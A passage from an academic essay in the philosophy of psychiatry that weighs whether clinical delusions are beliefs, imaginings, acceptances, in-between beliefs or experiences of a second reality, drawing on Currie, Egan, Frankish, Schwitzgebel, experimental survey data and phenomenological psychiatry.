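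Delusions also differ from typical imaginings in voluntary control. Sinhababu can imagine at will that someone is juggling pineapples in front of him, but he can't make himself believe it. Patients do not seem able to start or stop their delusions at will. Currie could reply that some imaginings come unbidden, such as gruesome scenes from a horror film, and that nobody tries to stop imagining what he takes to be a fact. This is a fair answer, but it makes a delusion a very unusual imagining, one that the patient can't control, takes to be true and may defend for years. If delusions are so unlike daydreams, the behaviour of daydreamers is weaker evidence of how we should expect deluded patients to act.

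Currie also has to explain why the patient makes this mistake about one imagining and not about all of them. Bayne and Pacherie, whose critique Porcher and Noordhof both discuss, thought a general failure to recognise imaginings would show up more widely. The man who says his wife is an impostor would then also mistake his idle daydreams for beliefs. Perhaps he makes the mistake only when a strange experience, such as seeing her face without the usual feeling of familiarity, prompts the imagining and seems to confirm it. But an experience that powerful might produce a belief directly, without any imagining.

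Miyazono (2019), in *How to Distinguish Belief from Imagination*, asks how patients come to regard their delusions as beliefs. On one theory, people find out what they believe by observing their own behaviour. A husband who notices that he has never gone to the police about the impostor should conclude that he is only imagining her. Since patients usually say that they believe their delusions, they must have some other way of telling. One possibility that Miyazono discusses is that believing feels different from imagining, and that delusions feel like beliefs. Currie can explain the patient's mistake by a lost sense of agency, but if delusions feel like beliefs, doxasticists have a simpler explanation.

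### A state between belief and imagination

Andy Egan agreed with Currie that delusions have too little influence to be typical beliefs, but he thought they have too much to be typical imaginings. Sinhababu illustrates the problem with Fred, a 59-year-old man who came home and asked his wife Wilma where Wilma was. When she answered that she was right there, he firmly denied that she was his wife and said Wilma had probably gone out and would come back later. Fred inferred from his delusion that the real Wilma must be somewhere else, but he seems to have been no more worried than if she had gone shopping.

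In 2009 Egan proposed that people like Fred are in a state "in between paradigmatic belief and paradigmatic imagination", which he called bimagination. He argued that the parts of a state's functional role can occur separately. A state could arise as imaginings do but guide action as beliefs do, or respond to evidence like an imagining but lead to sincere assertion like a belief. If so, a delusion need not have the whole role of either state. Delusions often affect a patient's thought and conduct less than beliefs should, but more than imaginings should.

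Porcher accepts that the parts can separate but objects that Egan's new label only restates the observations it was supposed to explain. If every new combination of effects deserves its own attitude, he argues, we could just as well say that delusion is an attitude with exactly the features it has. The delusion of being dead also affects people differently from the delusion that a relative is an impostor, so each might need its own attitude.

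Noordhof objects that Egan designed bimagination to fit delusions, so the fit is not evidence for it. To explain anything further, Egan would have to say when bimagining something affects a person's emotions, when it combines with beliefs, and why it leads to action only sometimes. Egan expected such states to be rare because they are maladaptive. That would explain why we don't come across bimagination elsewhere, but not what the state does, and it leaves few other cases to study.

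Amy Kind discusses the supposed continuum between belief and imagination in a chapter of *Belief, Imagination, and Delusion*, edited by Ema Sullivan-Bissett (2024). Noordhof takes an example from her. Someone whose partner has just died may hear a noise in the next room and think for a moment that it is their partner. The death has not sunk in, but nobody would deny that the mourner believes it happened. A belief can therefore fail to connect with a person's other beliefs without being partly an imagining. The example gives doxasticists only limited help, because the mourner's lapse is brief and likely to end painfully as soon as they remember, whereas Bleuler's patients lived alongside their delusions for decades. Kind's argument makes it harder to infer a hybrid state from poor integration alone, but the two sides still disagree about whether a hybrid state explains more than a belief working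 under bad conditions.

Sinhababu offers an explanation of the Capgras delusion that doesn't require a hybrid attitude. Recognising a face normally involves both identifying whose it is and feeling that it is familiar, and one can fail without the other. In one study, people with prosopagnosia, who cannot identify faces, picked out which of two faces they had seen before only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. But they preferred that face 70 per cent of the time, presumably because it felt familiar. Capgras patients, by contrast, can identify a loved one's face but don't feel that it is familiar, so the belief that they are looking at an impostor returns whenever they see it.

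Sinhababu also tries to show why such a belief might have few other effects. If he woke up and his whole body looked blue, he would probably come to believe that he was blue, without knowing why and without changing much else in his view of the world. He might try to wash the colour off, but would otherwise carry on much as before. This explains well how a strange belief can remain isolated, but the example favours his case because being blue has few practical consequences. A missing wife has many, which the calm Capgras patient ignores.

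### A policy for speech and reasoning

The third proposal starts from the idea that delusions are closely connected to language. Frankish (2014), in *Are Delusions Acceptances?*, asks whether we would guess what patients' delusions were if they did not tell us. We might see that someone was withdrawn and neglecting herself, but we would probably not guess that she thought she was dead. Most people who say they are dead do not arrange their own funeral, although one early patient did.

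Frankish explains this with a two-level picture of the mind. The lower level consists of credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1, and desires of varying strength. These guide most behaviour without conscious thought. The upper level consists of acceptances, which are policies of using a claim as a premise in conscious reasoning. A lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent argues from that premise in court, whatever she privately thinks. An acceptance amounts to an ordinary belief if the person uses it as a premise in all her deliberation, except in special cases like the lawyer's. On the anti-doxasticist version, a delusion is an acceptance whose use is more restricted. A man may use the premise that his wife is an impostor when he talks to his doctor but exclude it when deciding where to live, because he does not want to leave his home or lose his family.

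Frankish's view can explain why the patient eats the food he says is poisoned. In the earlier calculation, he should eat only if he puts the probability of poison below 1 per cent. His credence could be that low, which would lead him to eat, even while his policy leads him to argue sincerely that the nurses are poisoning him. JK's reply about her heartbeat also makes sense as reasoning from a premise that she has accepted and will not give up.

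Frankish's account resembles Dutta's division between implicit and explicit beliefs, but Frankish adds that a patient might keep a claim at the upper level because she wants to, though usually not consciously. This is plausible for some delusions. A stroke patient who denies that her left arm is paralysed, for example, may badly want nothing to be wrong with her. But Noordhof asks why anyone would adopt a policy of accepting that she is dead. The natural answer is that she takes it to be true, which anti-doxasticists deny. Frankish suggests looking for another answer in each patient's motives. Until someone finds one, his account explains how a delusion could remain separate from a patient's behaviour better than it explains why she has the delusion.

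Dub (2014) tries to fill this gap in *Delusions as Acceptances*. He calls delusions "pathological acceptances" that patients form because of pathological cognitive feelings, such as the sense that something is unfamiliar or significant. In a longer 2017 paper, which Noordhof discusses, he argues that patients experience these feelings as internal evidence. For example, a husband feels a strong sense of unfamiliarity when he looks at his wife, accepts that she is an impostor, and goes on accepting it as long as the feeling persists.

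Dub thinks such feelings are useful in healthy people because they produce a temporary simulated belief, which lets a person respond quickly to an alarm without revising everything else she believes. Someone who hears footsteps in her house at night can reason as if there were a burglar before she has worked out whether that is likely. In a deluded patient, the alarm keeps sounding. This explains why the patient did not choose the delusion and cannot easily drop it, which would be hard to explain if the delusion were simply a policy.

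Noordhof is not convinced that the temporary state is anything other than a belief. People may form beliefs quickly, on the strength of a feeling, and test them later. Many patients also elaborate their delusions, which is surprising if the state exists to prevent wider changes in what they think. The feeling alone does not explain the assertion either. A man who merely felt that his wife was unfamiliar could say so, and would seem to need another reason to say that she is somebody else.

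Dub also holds that a patient who comes to believe the content of his delusion is no longer deluded. Suppose one man says calmly that his wife is an impostor, and another becomes so convinced of it that he goes out to search for his real wife. On this view the second man has recovered from his delusion, though most people would say it had got worse. In Noordhof's more modest version, the patient cannot quite take the delusion to be true, because it conflicts with what he sees and what people tell him, but he cannot get rid of it either. That describes the woman who did not know whether to believe her mother's voice or her mother's denial, but not patients who have no such doubts.

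### What the accounts predict

The table compares the four accounts. Where an account leaves a prediction open, the table notes it.

| Account | Speech | Inference | Feeling | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currie: imagining mistaken for belief | Sincere assertion, including "I believe it" | Mostly within the imagined story; conflicting beliefs remain | Usually weaker than a belief would cause | Little beyond talk |
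| Egan: bimagination | Sincere assertion | More than from imagining, less than from belief | Left open | Some, but the account does not settle when |
| Frankish: acceptance as a policy | Assertion and argument | Conscious reasoning uses the claim, within limits | Distress that the delusion does not shape | Deliberate acts may follow the claim; unreflective ones do not |
| Dub: acceptance based on a feeling | Assertion that lasts as long as the feeling | Local reasoning, little revision elsewhere | A strong feeling causes the delusion | Usually limited, but it can be strong |

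Porcher borrows a test from Dub's earlier work to see how much of the dispute is only about the word "belief". Under this test, a dispute is merely verbal if the two sides cannot state it without the disputed word. Much of the argument between doxasticists and their opponents may well fail the test, but some of the differences in the table pass it. For example, Frankish expects a patient's unreflective behaviour to show distress in a "raw uninterpreted form". A woman who thinks she is dead might cry or stop washing, but nothing in this behaviour would suggest death in particular. A researcher could look for such differences without deciding what to call the delusion.

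Patients who become violent or stop eating because of their delusions are the most obvious problem for the view that delusions are imaginings. In a comment on Levy's post, the philosopher Philip Gerrans, who defends a view related to Currie's, replies that imagination drives action more often than we think. His example is a parent whose teenager is late home. She phones friends and drives around the neighbourhood because acting out the thought that the child has been kidnapped relieves her anxiety, not because she believes it.

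The example is weaker than it looks, because the parent may be acting on a small degree of confidence. If she thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that her child is hurt, she has good reason to phone round. Action that comes from imagining alone also tends to stay within safe limits. Sinhababu observes that children who make mud pies do not usually eat the mud. Patients who starve themselves because they think they are dead go far beyond those limits. If imagining can make someone do that, Currie cannot explain the calm patient's inaction simply by saying that he is imagining.

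Egan can accommodate violent patients more easily, because bimagination is supposed to have some of belief's effects. But unless he can say which patients it will affect in this way, his view is compatible with any behaviour. Frankish can say that a man who phones the police about an impostor is following his policy because he expects, perhaps unconsciously, to benefit from it. Noordhof thinks this makes the man harder to understand than if he believed that his wife was missing. It is also hard to see which desires the policy would satisfy for a patient who refuses food. Dub allows feelings to affect behaviour strongly, and he extends his account to phobias, which can make people go to great lengths to avoid spiders. But that undermines one of his reasons for denying that delusions are beliefs, namely that they influence action so little.

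Ordinary behaviour can also hide a delusion's influence. Porcher quotes the writer Esmé Weijun Wang, who once woke her husband, crying with joy, to tell him that they were both dead. She concluded that she was in an afterlife and had a second chance to be compassionate, so she was kind to telemarketers and didn't get annoyed with her computer. She also thought it made sense "to play-act normalcy". Someone who saw only her daily routine might have concluded that the delusion had no effect on it, when it was her reason for carrying on. Wang's case fits doxasticism better than any row of the table, since the delusion influenced her inferences, mood and conduct.

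Neither side needs to claim that its account fits every delusion. Noordhof uses "weak non-doxasticism" for the view that only some delusions are not beliefs, and he thinks it is more defensible than the claim that none are. Even so, he concludes that doxasticists currently have the better explanations. That seems right about Wang, but the man who enjoys his lunch is a harder case for them. A low credence in his delusion, combined with a sincere policy of asserting it, explains his behaviour rather well.

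Offering the sealed meal suggested earlier could help to test this explanation. A man who merely accepts that the ward's food is poisoned should take whichever meal is nearer when he is hungry, and insist on the sealed one only when someone asks him to explain his choice before he makes it. Dutta's two-compartment account makes the same prediction, so the result could not show whether the delusion was an acceptance or an explicit belief, and the two accounts may then differ only in terminology.

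## The view that some delusions are neither clearly believed nor clearly not believed

Doxasticists and most of their opponents assume that the man who gladly ate his lunch either believed that the nurses were poisoning him or did not. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Mad Belief?*, a commentary on Bortolotti's book, suggests that some patients are in a state of in-between belief, with only some of the dispositions typical of believing the delusion, so that neither answer is quite right for them.

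### Belief as a set of dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, as sugar tends to dissolve in water. Schwitzgebel had already defended a dispositional theory of belief in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002). On this theory, to believe something is to have the dispositions people ordinarily associate with believing it, including dispositions to act and speak, to draw inferences, and to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise. Most of these dispositions, like the disposition to pick up an umbrella when it rains, depend on what else the person wants or thinks.

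To show that a belief must have roughly the usual effects, Schwitzgebel imagines a woman called Daiyu who supposedly believes most pearls are white. She says most pearls are black, and she would not suggest pearls to a friend looking for white jewellery. The only effects of her supposed belief are that she flushes on the left side of her body when she talks on the telephone, and says "seventeen" when someone asks her for a number between one and twenty. Schwitzgebel thinks it is clear that Daiyu does not believe this about pearls.

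Schwitzgebel therefore disagrees with Miyazono and Bortolotti, who argued that a delusion might be a malfunctioning belief, as a diseased kidney is still a kidney. He holds that a state is a belief only if it plays the role of a belief in the person who has it, whatever similar states do in other people. But Daiyu's case does not decide between the two theories. In the story, her state came from watching the sun set over the Pacific for four seconds, not from the mechanisms that normally produce beliefs, so Miyazono and Bortolotti could also deny that it is a belief.

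We can then imagine a long series of people between Daiyu and an ordinary believer, each with slightly more of the usual dispositions than the one before. No single addition seems enough to turn a non-believer into a believer, so there will be borderline cases in the middle. The word "tall" has borderline cases too. If someone asks whether a man of five foot eleven is tall, the best answer is often his height. Schwitzgebel thinks that for some patients we should likewise describe what they are disposed to do, without saying whether they believe the delusion.

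### The dispositions of the man at lunch

Schwitzgebel mentions a patient who happily eats food from the nurses she suspects, but he doesn't list her dispositions. The table lists those of the man Parnas and colleagues describe.

| Someone who believes the nurses are poisoning his food tends to | The patient |
|---|---|
| say so sincerely when the subject comes up | Has this disposition |
| refuse the food or ask for something else | Lacks it |
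| feel afraid when the plate arrives | Apparently lacks it, since he eats gladly |
| defend the claim when someone questions it | Not recorded, though many deluded patients do |
| expect to feel ill after a meal | Not recorded |
| warn other patients and visitors | Not recorded |
| feel relieved if somebody else takes over the cooking | Not recorded |

He eats the food but, when asked, says it is poisoned. If we say that he believes it is poisoned, a listener will wrongly expect him to refuse it, and if we say that he does not believe this, the listener will wrongly expect him to admit that the food is fine. Filling in the rest of the table might make one answer more appropriate. A man who warned every visitor would be closer to believing, and one who only repeated the accusation would be further from it. But if the completed table were still mixed, there would be no further fact to discover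 about whether he really believed it.

In-between belief is therefore different from being unsure. A man who thinks there is an even chance that his lunch is poisoned has a definite attitude, which should be enough to stop him from eating it. The deluded patient, however, may speak with complete confidence. The term "in-between belief" means that the patient does not fit any of the usual descriptions well. It does not refer to a new attitude with its own role, as Egan's "bimagination" was meant to.

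But the label doesn't explain why the man says one thing and does another, or help us predict what he will do tomorrow. Schwitzgebel also gives no rule for weighing the dispositions against each other, even though refusing to eat the food seems much more important to believing it is poisoned than feeling relieved about a change of cook.

### Excuses and missing dispositions

People do not always show the dispositions they have, so the table may be wrong about what the patient lacks. Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, distinguishes two reasons why someone might not act as we expect a believer to. If you are planning a surprise party, you say nothing about it while the guest of honour is in the room. You are still disposed to talk about the party, but her presence excuses your silence. The case is different for a man who took a vow of silence twenty years ago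 and has since lost any tendency to say what he thinks. His vow explains his silence by explaining why he no longer has the disposition.

Tumulty uses this distinction against Bayne and Pacherie, who had relied on Schwitzgebel's theory to defend doxasticism. They argued that deluded patients often fail to act because their circumstances are abnormal. Tumulty replies that abnormal circumstances help the doxasticist only if they are excuses. Fear of being kept in hospital could be one. A man with the Capgras delusion might be ready to call the police about his missing wife and hold back only because he expects them to have him committed. But if he loves her and thinks she is in danger, rescuing her should matter more to him than avoiding a temporary stay in hospital. Tumulty thinks the excuse works only if he has some further belief, such as that he could not look for her himself from inside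 a hospital.

Loss of motivation is a less reliable excuse. It might leave the disposition to act intact, as an empty fuel tank stops a car without changing the engine. However, Tumulty cites research suggesting that some people with schizophrenia fail to pursue a benefit because it does not stand out to them as important, or because they cannot keep it in mind. They may then have lost the disposition to act, as the silent man lost his disposition to speak. If so, loss of motivation could explain why a patient never complains to the police without showing that he fully believes in the plot. This objection applies only to doxasticists who accept a dispositional theory of belief. Miyazono and Bortolotti do not need one, since on their theory a belief can fail to have its usual effects.

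In *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, Tumulty (2011) also reverses Bortolotti's double-standards objection, accepting the comparison between delusions and irrational everyday convictions but concluding that people may not fully believe those convictions either. This position is consistent, but it means that much of what we casually call belief is only partly belief. Tumulty makes this easier to accept by allowing people to keep using "belief" as shorthand. For example, a therapist may say that her patient believes the delusion as long as this will not mislead her colleagues about what the patient is likely to do.

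She adds that we use talk of belief to influence people as well as to describe them. If a woman says her boss is kind and a friend points out that she never trusts him with anything, she may start to trust him more or withdraw the remark, and either response brings her words and conduct closer together. Tumulty thinks deluded patients often fail to respond to such correction, which is another reason to doubt that they fully believe their delusions. Bortolotti answers that many do respond. She cites what she calls emerging and inconclusive evidence that cognitive behavioural therapy can weaken delusions when patients also take effective medication. She also quotes a patient who devised a "four-step system" for recognising delusions, arguing against them and replacing them. But success in therapy would not refute Tumulty, because a patient who gives up a delusion once shown that she does not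 act on it may never have fully believed it.

### Whether clinicians can do without belief

Bortolotti finds Schwitzgebel's view "very plausible". She mainly objects to an older version, on which the more rational a state is, the more it counts as a belief. She rejects any such link between belief and rationality, but Schwitzgebel does not rely on one, since he judges a state only by whether it has the effects of a belief. She accepts that weakly endorsed delusions are borderline cases, and that the idea of in-between belief might help describe people with advanced dementia, who may no longer be able to connect a delusion with the rest of their life story. But she still thinks that patients endorse typical delusions firmly enough to believe them.

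Schwitzgebel and Bortolotti disagree mainly about how many delusions are borderline. Schwitzgebel noticed that Bortolotti came close to his view near the end of her book, where she wrote that most delusions are integrated into the patient's account of their life only "to some extent, and with limitations". He asked her how this fits with the claim that delusions are beliefs. She answered that her modest notion of belief already allows for such limitations.

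Bortolotti also asks what an in-between delusion is. It could be a belief whose content nobody can specify, or something that is half belief and half imagining. Tumulty has a good reply. If you sing "Tea for Two" badly, that doesn't mean you are singing another song well. Similarly, a patient can fit the description of a believer badly without being in some other state that we have yet to name.

Bortolotti's practical worry about judgements of autonomy and responsibility is more serious. If a patient only partly believes his delusion, a court or clinician might have to treat him as partly autonomous. Schwitzgebel replies that these questions are complicated, and that a theory that made them simple would be misleading. He is right that convenience does not make a theory true. But a court has to reach a verdict, so it would need a rule for borderline cases, which his theory does not supply.

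Bayne and Hattiangadi (2013), in *Belief and its bedfellows*, discuss Bridget, who explains the constant traffic to her son's bedroom as the result of his busy social life. She becomes uncomfortable whenever drugs are mentioned, and much of her behaviour suggests that she believes he is dealing them. Like the patient, she says one thing and seems to act on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Bayne and Hattiangadi, with Bortolotti, among those who challenge Schwitzgebel on the grounds that delusions explain and predict intentional action as beliefs do.

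Clinicians routinely attribute beliefs to patients to explain and predict their behavior. If a patient who says that the food is poisoned pushes his plate away, the obvious explanation is that he believes it. The nurse can also predict things he has not yet done, such as refusing tablets from the same staff, which she could not predict from a list of his past actions alone. Bortolotti and Miyazono point out that attributing delusions to people often serves the same purpose as attributing beliefs to them, because it helps others understand and anticipate what they do.

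This is a strong reason to keep using the word "belief" for patients who act on their delusions, but a much weaker one for the man who says his food is poisoned but eats it. A nurse who assumed he believed this would wrongly expect him to go hungry. It would help her more to know that he complains but eats well. Schwitzgebel only needs to say that "belief" is a poor guide to what some patients will do, which can be true even if it is a good guide for others.

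### Whether everyday terms suit delusion at all

Porcher develops a more general doubt from an argument about experience. Its premises are that believing something feels a certain way, and that living with double bookkeeping does not feel that way. Patients often describe their delusions hesitantly, with phrases such as "kind of" and "it's like". The mathematician John Nash told an interviewer that his were "kind of like a dream". Porcher takes such phrases as a sign that the patients are not straightforwardly reporting what they believe.

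This is not a very convincing argument against belief. Most beliefs don't come with a feeling. You have probably believed all day that Paris is in France without noticing any experience of believing it. People also hesitate when they describe an unusual pain, but that does not show that they doubt they are in pain. The patients may hesitate because what they are trying to describe is strange.

One of the patients Porcher quotes does make the ordinary vocabulary look inadequate. This patient had ideas about microwaves and Pepperidge Farm, an American brand of baked foods, along with strong fear and a feeling that nothing exists. The patient had always somewhat doubted the ideas and knew how irrational they sounded, but had acted for long periods as if they were unquestionably true. This is almost the reverse of the man at lunch, who speaks with conviction but does not act accordingly. Calling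 both in-between believers would be correct on Schwitzgebel's account, but would hide the most interesting difference between them.

Porcher concludes that the dispute over whether delusions are beliefs may matter less than philosophers suppose. "Belief" and "imagination" are vague everyday terms that leave out the cognitive and neural processes a scientific explanation would need. In a summary of his 2019 paper on double bookkeeping, Porcher calls the arguments on both sides inconclusive and recommends dropping such terms from the explanation of delusion. He would keep "belief" for practical settings such as therapy and the courts.

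Porcher's criticism also applies to in-between belief, because Schwitzgebel defines it by comparison with the everyday idea of a believer. If that idea fits delusions badly, measuring how far a patient departs from it will not reveal what causes the delusion. But researchers still need a starting point. They usually identify a delusion by asking the patient what he thinks is going on, and they will want to know which of his actions it influences. Bortolotti accepts that science may eventually replace the idea of belief, but asks how anyone could develop the replacement except by gradually revising the ideas we already have. Porcher's advice is sensible for a finished theory of delusion, but it is harder to follow before such a theory exists.

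### Whether speech or action should count for more

When a patient's words and actions conflict, a doxasticist could avoid an in-between answer by saying that sincere assertion is enough for belief. Schwitzgebel argues against this with an example that does not involve delusion. Juliet sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent, and may even have done research that she thinks proves it. But she is surprised when a black person says something clever, and her spontaneous reactions generally suggest that she thinks black people are less intelligent. Schwitzgebel had already treated such people as in-between cases in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*.

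His reason is that belief matters to us because it shapes how people act, react and think in general. He borrows a metaphor from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who called beliefs the maps by which we steer. Saying what we think is only one part of steering. If "belief" meant only sincere assertion, it would no longer explain most of what we use it to explain.

Juliet is closer to believing what she says than the patient at lunch is. Her opinion about equality presumably guides what she does when she stops to think, such as how she designs a study or argues with a colleague. Only her quick reactions go against it. The patient's accusation does not seem to guide what he does, even over a whole meal. If Juliet does not fully believe what she says, it is hard to see how he could.

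Speech is often the best evidence of which claim a person might believe, even if their actions are better evidence of how far they believe it. An action usually fits many beliefs, while a sentence can express exactly one. A man who leaves his lunch uneaten may be afraid of poison, or he may just dislike the food. As Frankish observed, we would rarely guess what someone's delusion was if they did not tell us.

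Many philosophers in this debate appeal to the everyday understanding of belief, which Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014) investigated in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*. In five online experiments, 635 people in the United States read short stories and answered questions about them. Most of the stories were about Don, who recovers from a brain injury but tells people that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine.

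The first experiment had 121 participants. In half of the stories Don went on eating, living and sleeping with Katherine as before, and in the other half he refused to do any of these. The researchers asked some participants whether Don believed that Katherine was an impostor, and others whether he thought so "at least on some level". Between 90 and 100 per cent of each group said yes, and Don's behaviour made no detectable difference. But with nearly everyone saying yes, there was little room for a difference. Participants also had to answer yes or no, so they could not say that Don believed it in some respects and not in others.

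In the second experiment, 202 participants each rated one statement about Don on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). In every version, Don kept living with Katherine as usual, but he called her an impostor either once or every day. The table gives the average ratings.

| Statement | Don says it once | Don says it every day |
|---|---|---|
| Don thinks Katherine is an impostor | 0.19 | 1.50 |
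| Don believes Katherine is an impostor | −0.76 | 1.54 |
| Don thinks Katherine is his wife | 1.40 | 0.68 |
| Don believes Katherine is his wife | 0.88 | −0.35 |

When Don repeated the claim every day, participants tended to agree that he believed it, and they no longer clearly agreed that he believed Katherine was his wife. His words seem to have outweighed how he acted toward her. But the columns differ in more than how often he spoke, because the "once" version also says that he never made the claim again, which could suggest that he had changed his mind or had not meant it.

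Rose and colleagues then asked 55 people to judge both claims about the Don who speaks every day. Those asked about what he thought gave average ratings of 1.63 for "impostor" and 0.70 for "wife". The researchers concluded that individual people attribute contradictory attitudes to him. They may well be right, but the averages do not show how many people agreed with both statements. Among those asked about what he believed, the average for "impostor" was 0.96, roughly "somewhat agree".

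The fourth experiment, with 137 participants, offered imagination as an alternative to belief. When the choice was between Don "at least on some level thinks" Katherine is an impostor and he is "just imagining" it, 90 per cent chose the first. When the choice was between "actually believes" and "just imagines", only 63 per cent chose belief, so more than a third preferred a description close to Currie's. Participants also overwhelmingly said that, given his evidence, Don should not believe or think that she was an impostor, so finding the belief reasonable does not explain why they attributed it to him.

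In the last experiment, Don had either a psychiatric disorder or a passion for mystery novels, and he now told his boss, either once or every day, that he was a foreign spy. Among the 120 participants, daily repetition raised average agreement that he believed it from 3.53 to 5.43 out of 7 when he had the disorder. When he was a fan of mysteries, it rose only from 3.37 to 4.27, just above the neutral point of 4. Perhaps participants suspected the fan of joking, in which case they were judging whether he meant his assertions as well as counting them.

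Participants took about 11 seconds to answer in both cases. Rose and colleagues argue that slower answers about the man with the disorder would have suggested reluctance to attribute belief to him. However, their figures are compatible with an average delay of up to about three seconds, so they do not rule out some hesitation.

Together, the experiments make it hard to claim that ordinary people refuse to call a delusion a belief when the patient does not act on it. This is especially awkward for Schwitzgebel and Tumulty, because they define belief by the dispositions that people ordinarily associate with it. If daily assertion is the most important of these, Don may fit the ordinary idea of a believer quite well. They could reply that the participants, who were not asked about this, might also have expected a believer to look for his real wife. Schwitzgebel could also argue for using the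 word "belief" more strictly than most people do, since we want to use it to explain action. Rose and colleagues accept that philosophers may have reasons to revise the everyday concept, though they regard a large departure from it as a drawback.

The findings are less relevant to the man at lunch. Living with a supposed impostor is not as plainly dangerous as eating supposed poison, and participants might have given more weight to Don's actions if those actions could have killed him. More importantly, the participants were judging how to describe a fictional man whose words and actions the researchers had already specified. Their answers are evidence about how people use the word "belief", but not about whether a real patient feels any fear when his plate arrives or would let a visitor eat from it.

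## The view that the delusion belongs to a second reality

Phenomenological psychiatrists think the man who says his meal is poisoned may be living in two realities at once, where the poisoning belongs to one and the meal to the other. They would begin by asking him what it is like to sit down to that meal. In their view, asking whether he believes the accusation assumes that he means it as an ordinary claim about the food.

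### Jaspers on the sense of reality

Karl Jaspers, whose *General Psychopathology* first appeared in 1913, thought it superficial to call a delusion a mistaken idea. A true delusion, he wrote, implies "a transformation in our total awareness of reality". He applied this only to primary delusions. We can understand how someone with severe depression becomes convinced of his own guilt, so Jaspers would have called that delusion secondary.

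A primary delusion often begins with a change of atmosphere, in which the patient feels tense and his surroundings seem significant in a way he can't explain. According to the German psychiatrist Hemmo Müller-Suur, cited by Parnas and colleagues, the patient is certain that something is happening before he knows what it is. Ordinarily a person notices a threat and then becomes afraid, but a patient interviewed by Stephensen and colleagues described a fear that was already there inside before it "found its target".

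Jaspers also noticed that these patients don't always behave like people who really have persecutors, and that their jealousy seems unlike that of someone with good reason to be jealous. He called their attitude to the delusion "peculiarly inconsequent at times", which is more cautious than the claim by Parnas and colleagues that patients usually never enact primary delusions. He thought that if a patient's whole sense of reality has changed, a "real" plot may no longer call for the usual response. But the same patient still treats food and cigarettes as real in the usual way, so the change can't have affected everything equally.

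### Schreber's two sets of books

The American psychologist Louis Sass revived the term "double bookkeeping" in his 1994 book *The Paradoxes of Delusion*. His main example was Schreber, an appeal judge in Saxony who spent thirteen years in asylums and published his memoirs in 1903. Schreber was certain that divine forces were changing him into a woman so that he could give birth to a new human race and redeem the world.

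The superintendent of Schreber's asylum wrote in a legal report that Schreber took his delusions for unassailable truth and found in them an adequate motive for action. In a reply that Porcher quotes, Schreber answered the first claim with a decisive yes and the second with "the strongest possible 'no'". He explained that his delusions concerned only God and the beyond, so they could never influence his behaviour in any worldly matter.

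Sass proposes that such patients keep two sets of mental books. One contains everyday thoughts, which the patient checks against the evidence and acts on. The other contains his delusions, for which he suspends both this checking and the usual connections to action and feeling. Gerrans illustrates the difference with a headache that makes someone think he has a brain tumour. In the first book, the thought soon disappears because he remembers a blow to the head at boxing practice. In the second, he doesn't look for a better explanation, so the thought stays.

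But a thought that a person doesn't check can still lead to action. PsyPost's *Dreams, deja vu and delusions caused by faulty reality testing* (2014) quotes Gerrans as saying that people who fail to dismiss such thoughts may elaborate and act on them, and even become a threat to themselves or others. Sass therefore needs to explain separately why thoughts in the second book have so little influence on what patients do.

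Schreber made this statement in a legal dispute over whether he was fit to manage his own affairs, so he had good reason to deny that his delusions affected his conduct. But they did affect some of what he did. He described standing in front of a mirror, stripped to the waist and wearing jewellery, and seeing his chest as a woman's. Sass takes him to be describing a way of seeing his body, not a change in its anatomy. Even if Sass is right, wearing the jewellery was an action that fitted the delusion. Perhaps Schreber did not count it as a worldly matter.

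A doxasticist can also explain most of Schreber's ordinary behaviour by the content of his delusions. Someone who firmly believes in a divine plan for the distant future may have no reason to eat or work differently from his neighbours. The man at lunch is harder to explain this way, because he accuses the people who bring his food.

Sass (2014), in *Delusion and double book-keeping*, connects the phenomenon with derealization, the feeling that one's surroundings are unreal. Stephensen (2023), in *Madness and its Double*, takes him to mean that the delusional and everyday worlds can coexist because both feel unreal to the patient. She doubts that this fits patients' accounts of their delusions, since many of those she interviewed described their psychotic reality as more real than the shared one.

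### Gallagher's theatre

Gallagher (2009), in *Delusional realities*, took a similar idea from the philosophers William James and Alfred Schütz, who thought that people move between everyday life, which is the main reality, and others such as the worlds of novels, plays, games and dreams. Gallagher suggests that a person with a delusion has entered another reality of this kind. Theatregoers return to everyday life when the play ends, but some people with delusions never do. A delusional reality is also more private than a play, which is written for other people to understand.

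If patients can slip in and out of the delusional reality, they should sometimes be able to see from the everyday one how strange it is. Gallagher's example is an interview that the neurologist Michael Alexander and two colleagues published in 1979. The patient had symptoms of both the Capgras delusion and reduplicative paramnesia, in which a person claims that a familiar place exists in duplicate. He said that duplicates had replaced his house and family. When the interviewer asked whether it was unusual to have two families, he said that it was unbelievable and that he had tried and failed to understand it. He felt that he was "concocting a story", found it perfectly understandable that the interviewer did not believe him, and said that he would find the story extremely hard to believe if someone else told it.

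Gallagher's hypothesis may also explain why the patient happily ate the food his wife gave him. On this view, she was an impostor in the delusional reality but not in the everyday one, where he ate his meals.

Much of the interview makes sense without a second reality, since anyone who had really gone through something extraordinary might realise how it sounded and expect other people to doubt it. The man's feeling that he was making the story up is harder to explain this way. But he expressed that feeling while telling the story, so if he was moving between realities, he did so within a single answer. Gallagher recommended that researchers investigate how often patients shift between realities, how the shifts happen and whether they are more frequent early in the illness or in partial remission. Without such research, it is hard to tell a patient who switches realities from one who has a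 single, very mixed attitude to his story.

A blog commentary, *Gallagher on Delusional Realities* (2012), finds the hypothesis plausible but objects that Gallagher uses "world" in two senses. Sometimes the patient enters a different world, and sometimes he relates differently to the world he shares with others. In the example of the poisoned lunch, the poisoners are like characters in a play if "world" has the first sense, but they are the nurses on his ward if it has the second. The commentary adds that the central idea, that the patient takes his imagination for reality, is an old one from psychoanalysis. That idea would bring Gallagher close to Currie.

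### Two orientations in one person

Parnas and colleagues reject any comparison with fantasy. They also think a patient can have both orientations to reality at once, without alternating between them. An observer may have the impression of two people, one living in the everyday world and one in the delusional world, but for the patient both worlds are part of the same experience. Parnas and colleagues distinguish this from multiple personality, in which one personality takes over from another.

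They find the same doubleness in hallucinations. Their patients rarely confuse the voices they hear with real sounds, and typically think of them as thoughts, often until a clinician calls them voices. One patient knew that no man was standing there talking and that it was all happening in the patient's own head, but still called it "my reality".

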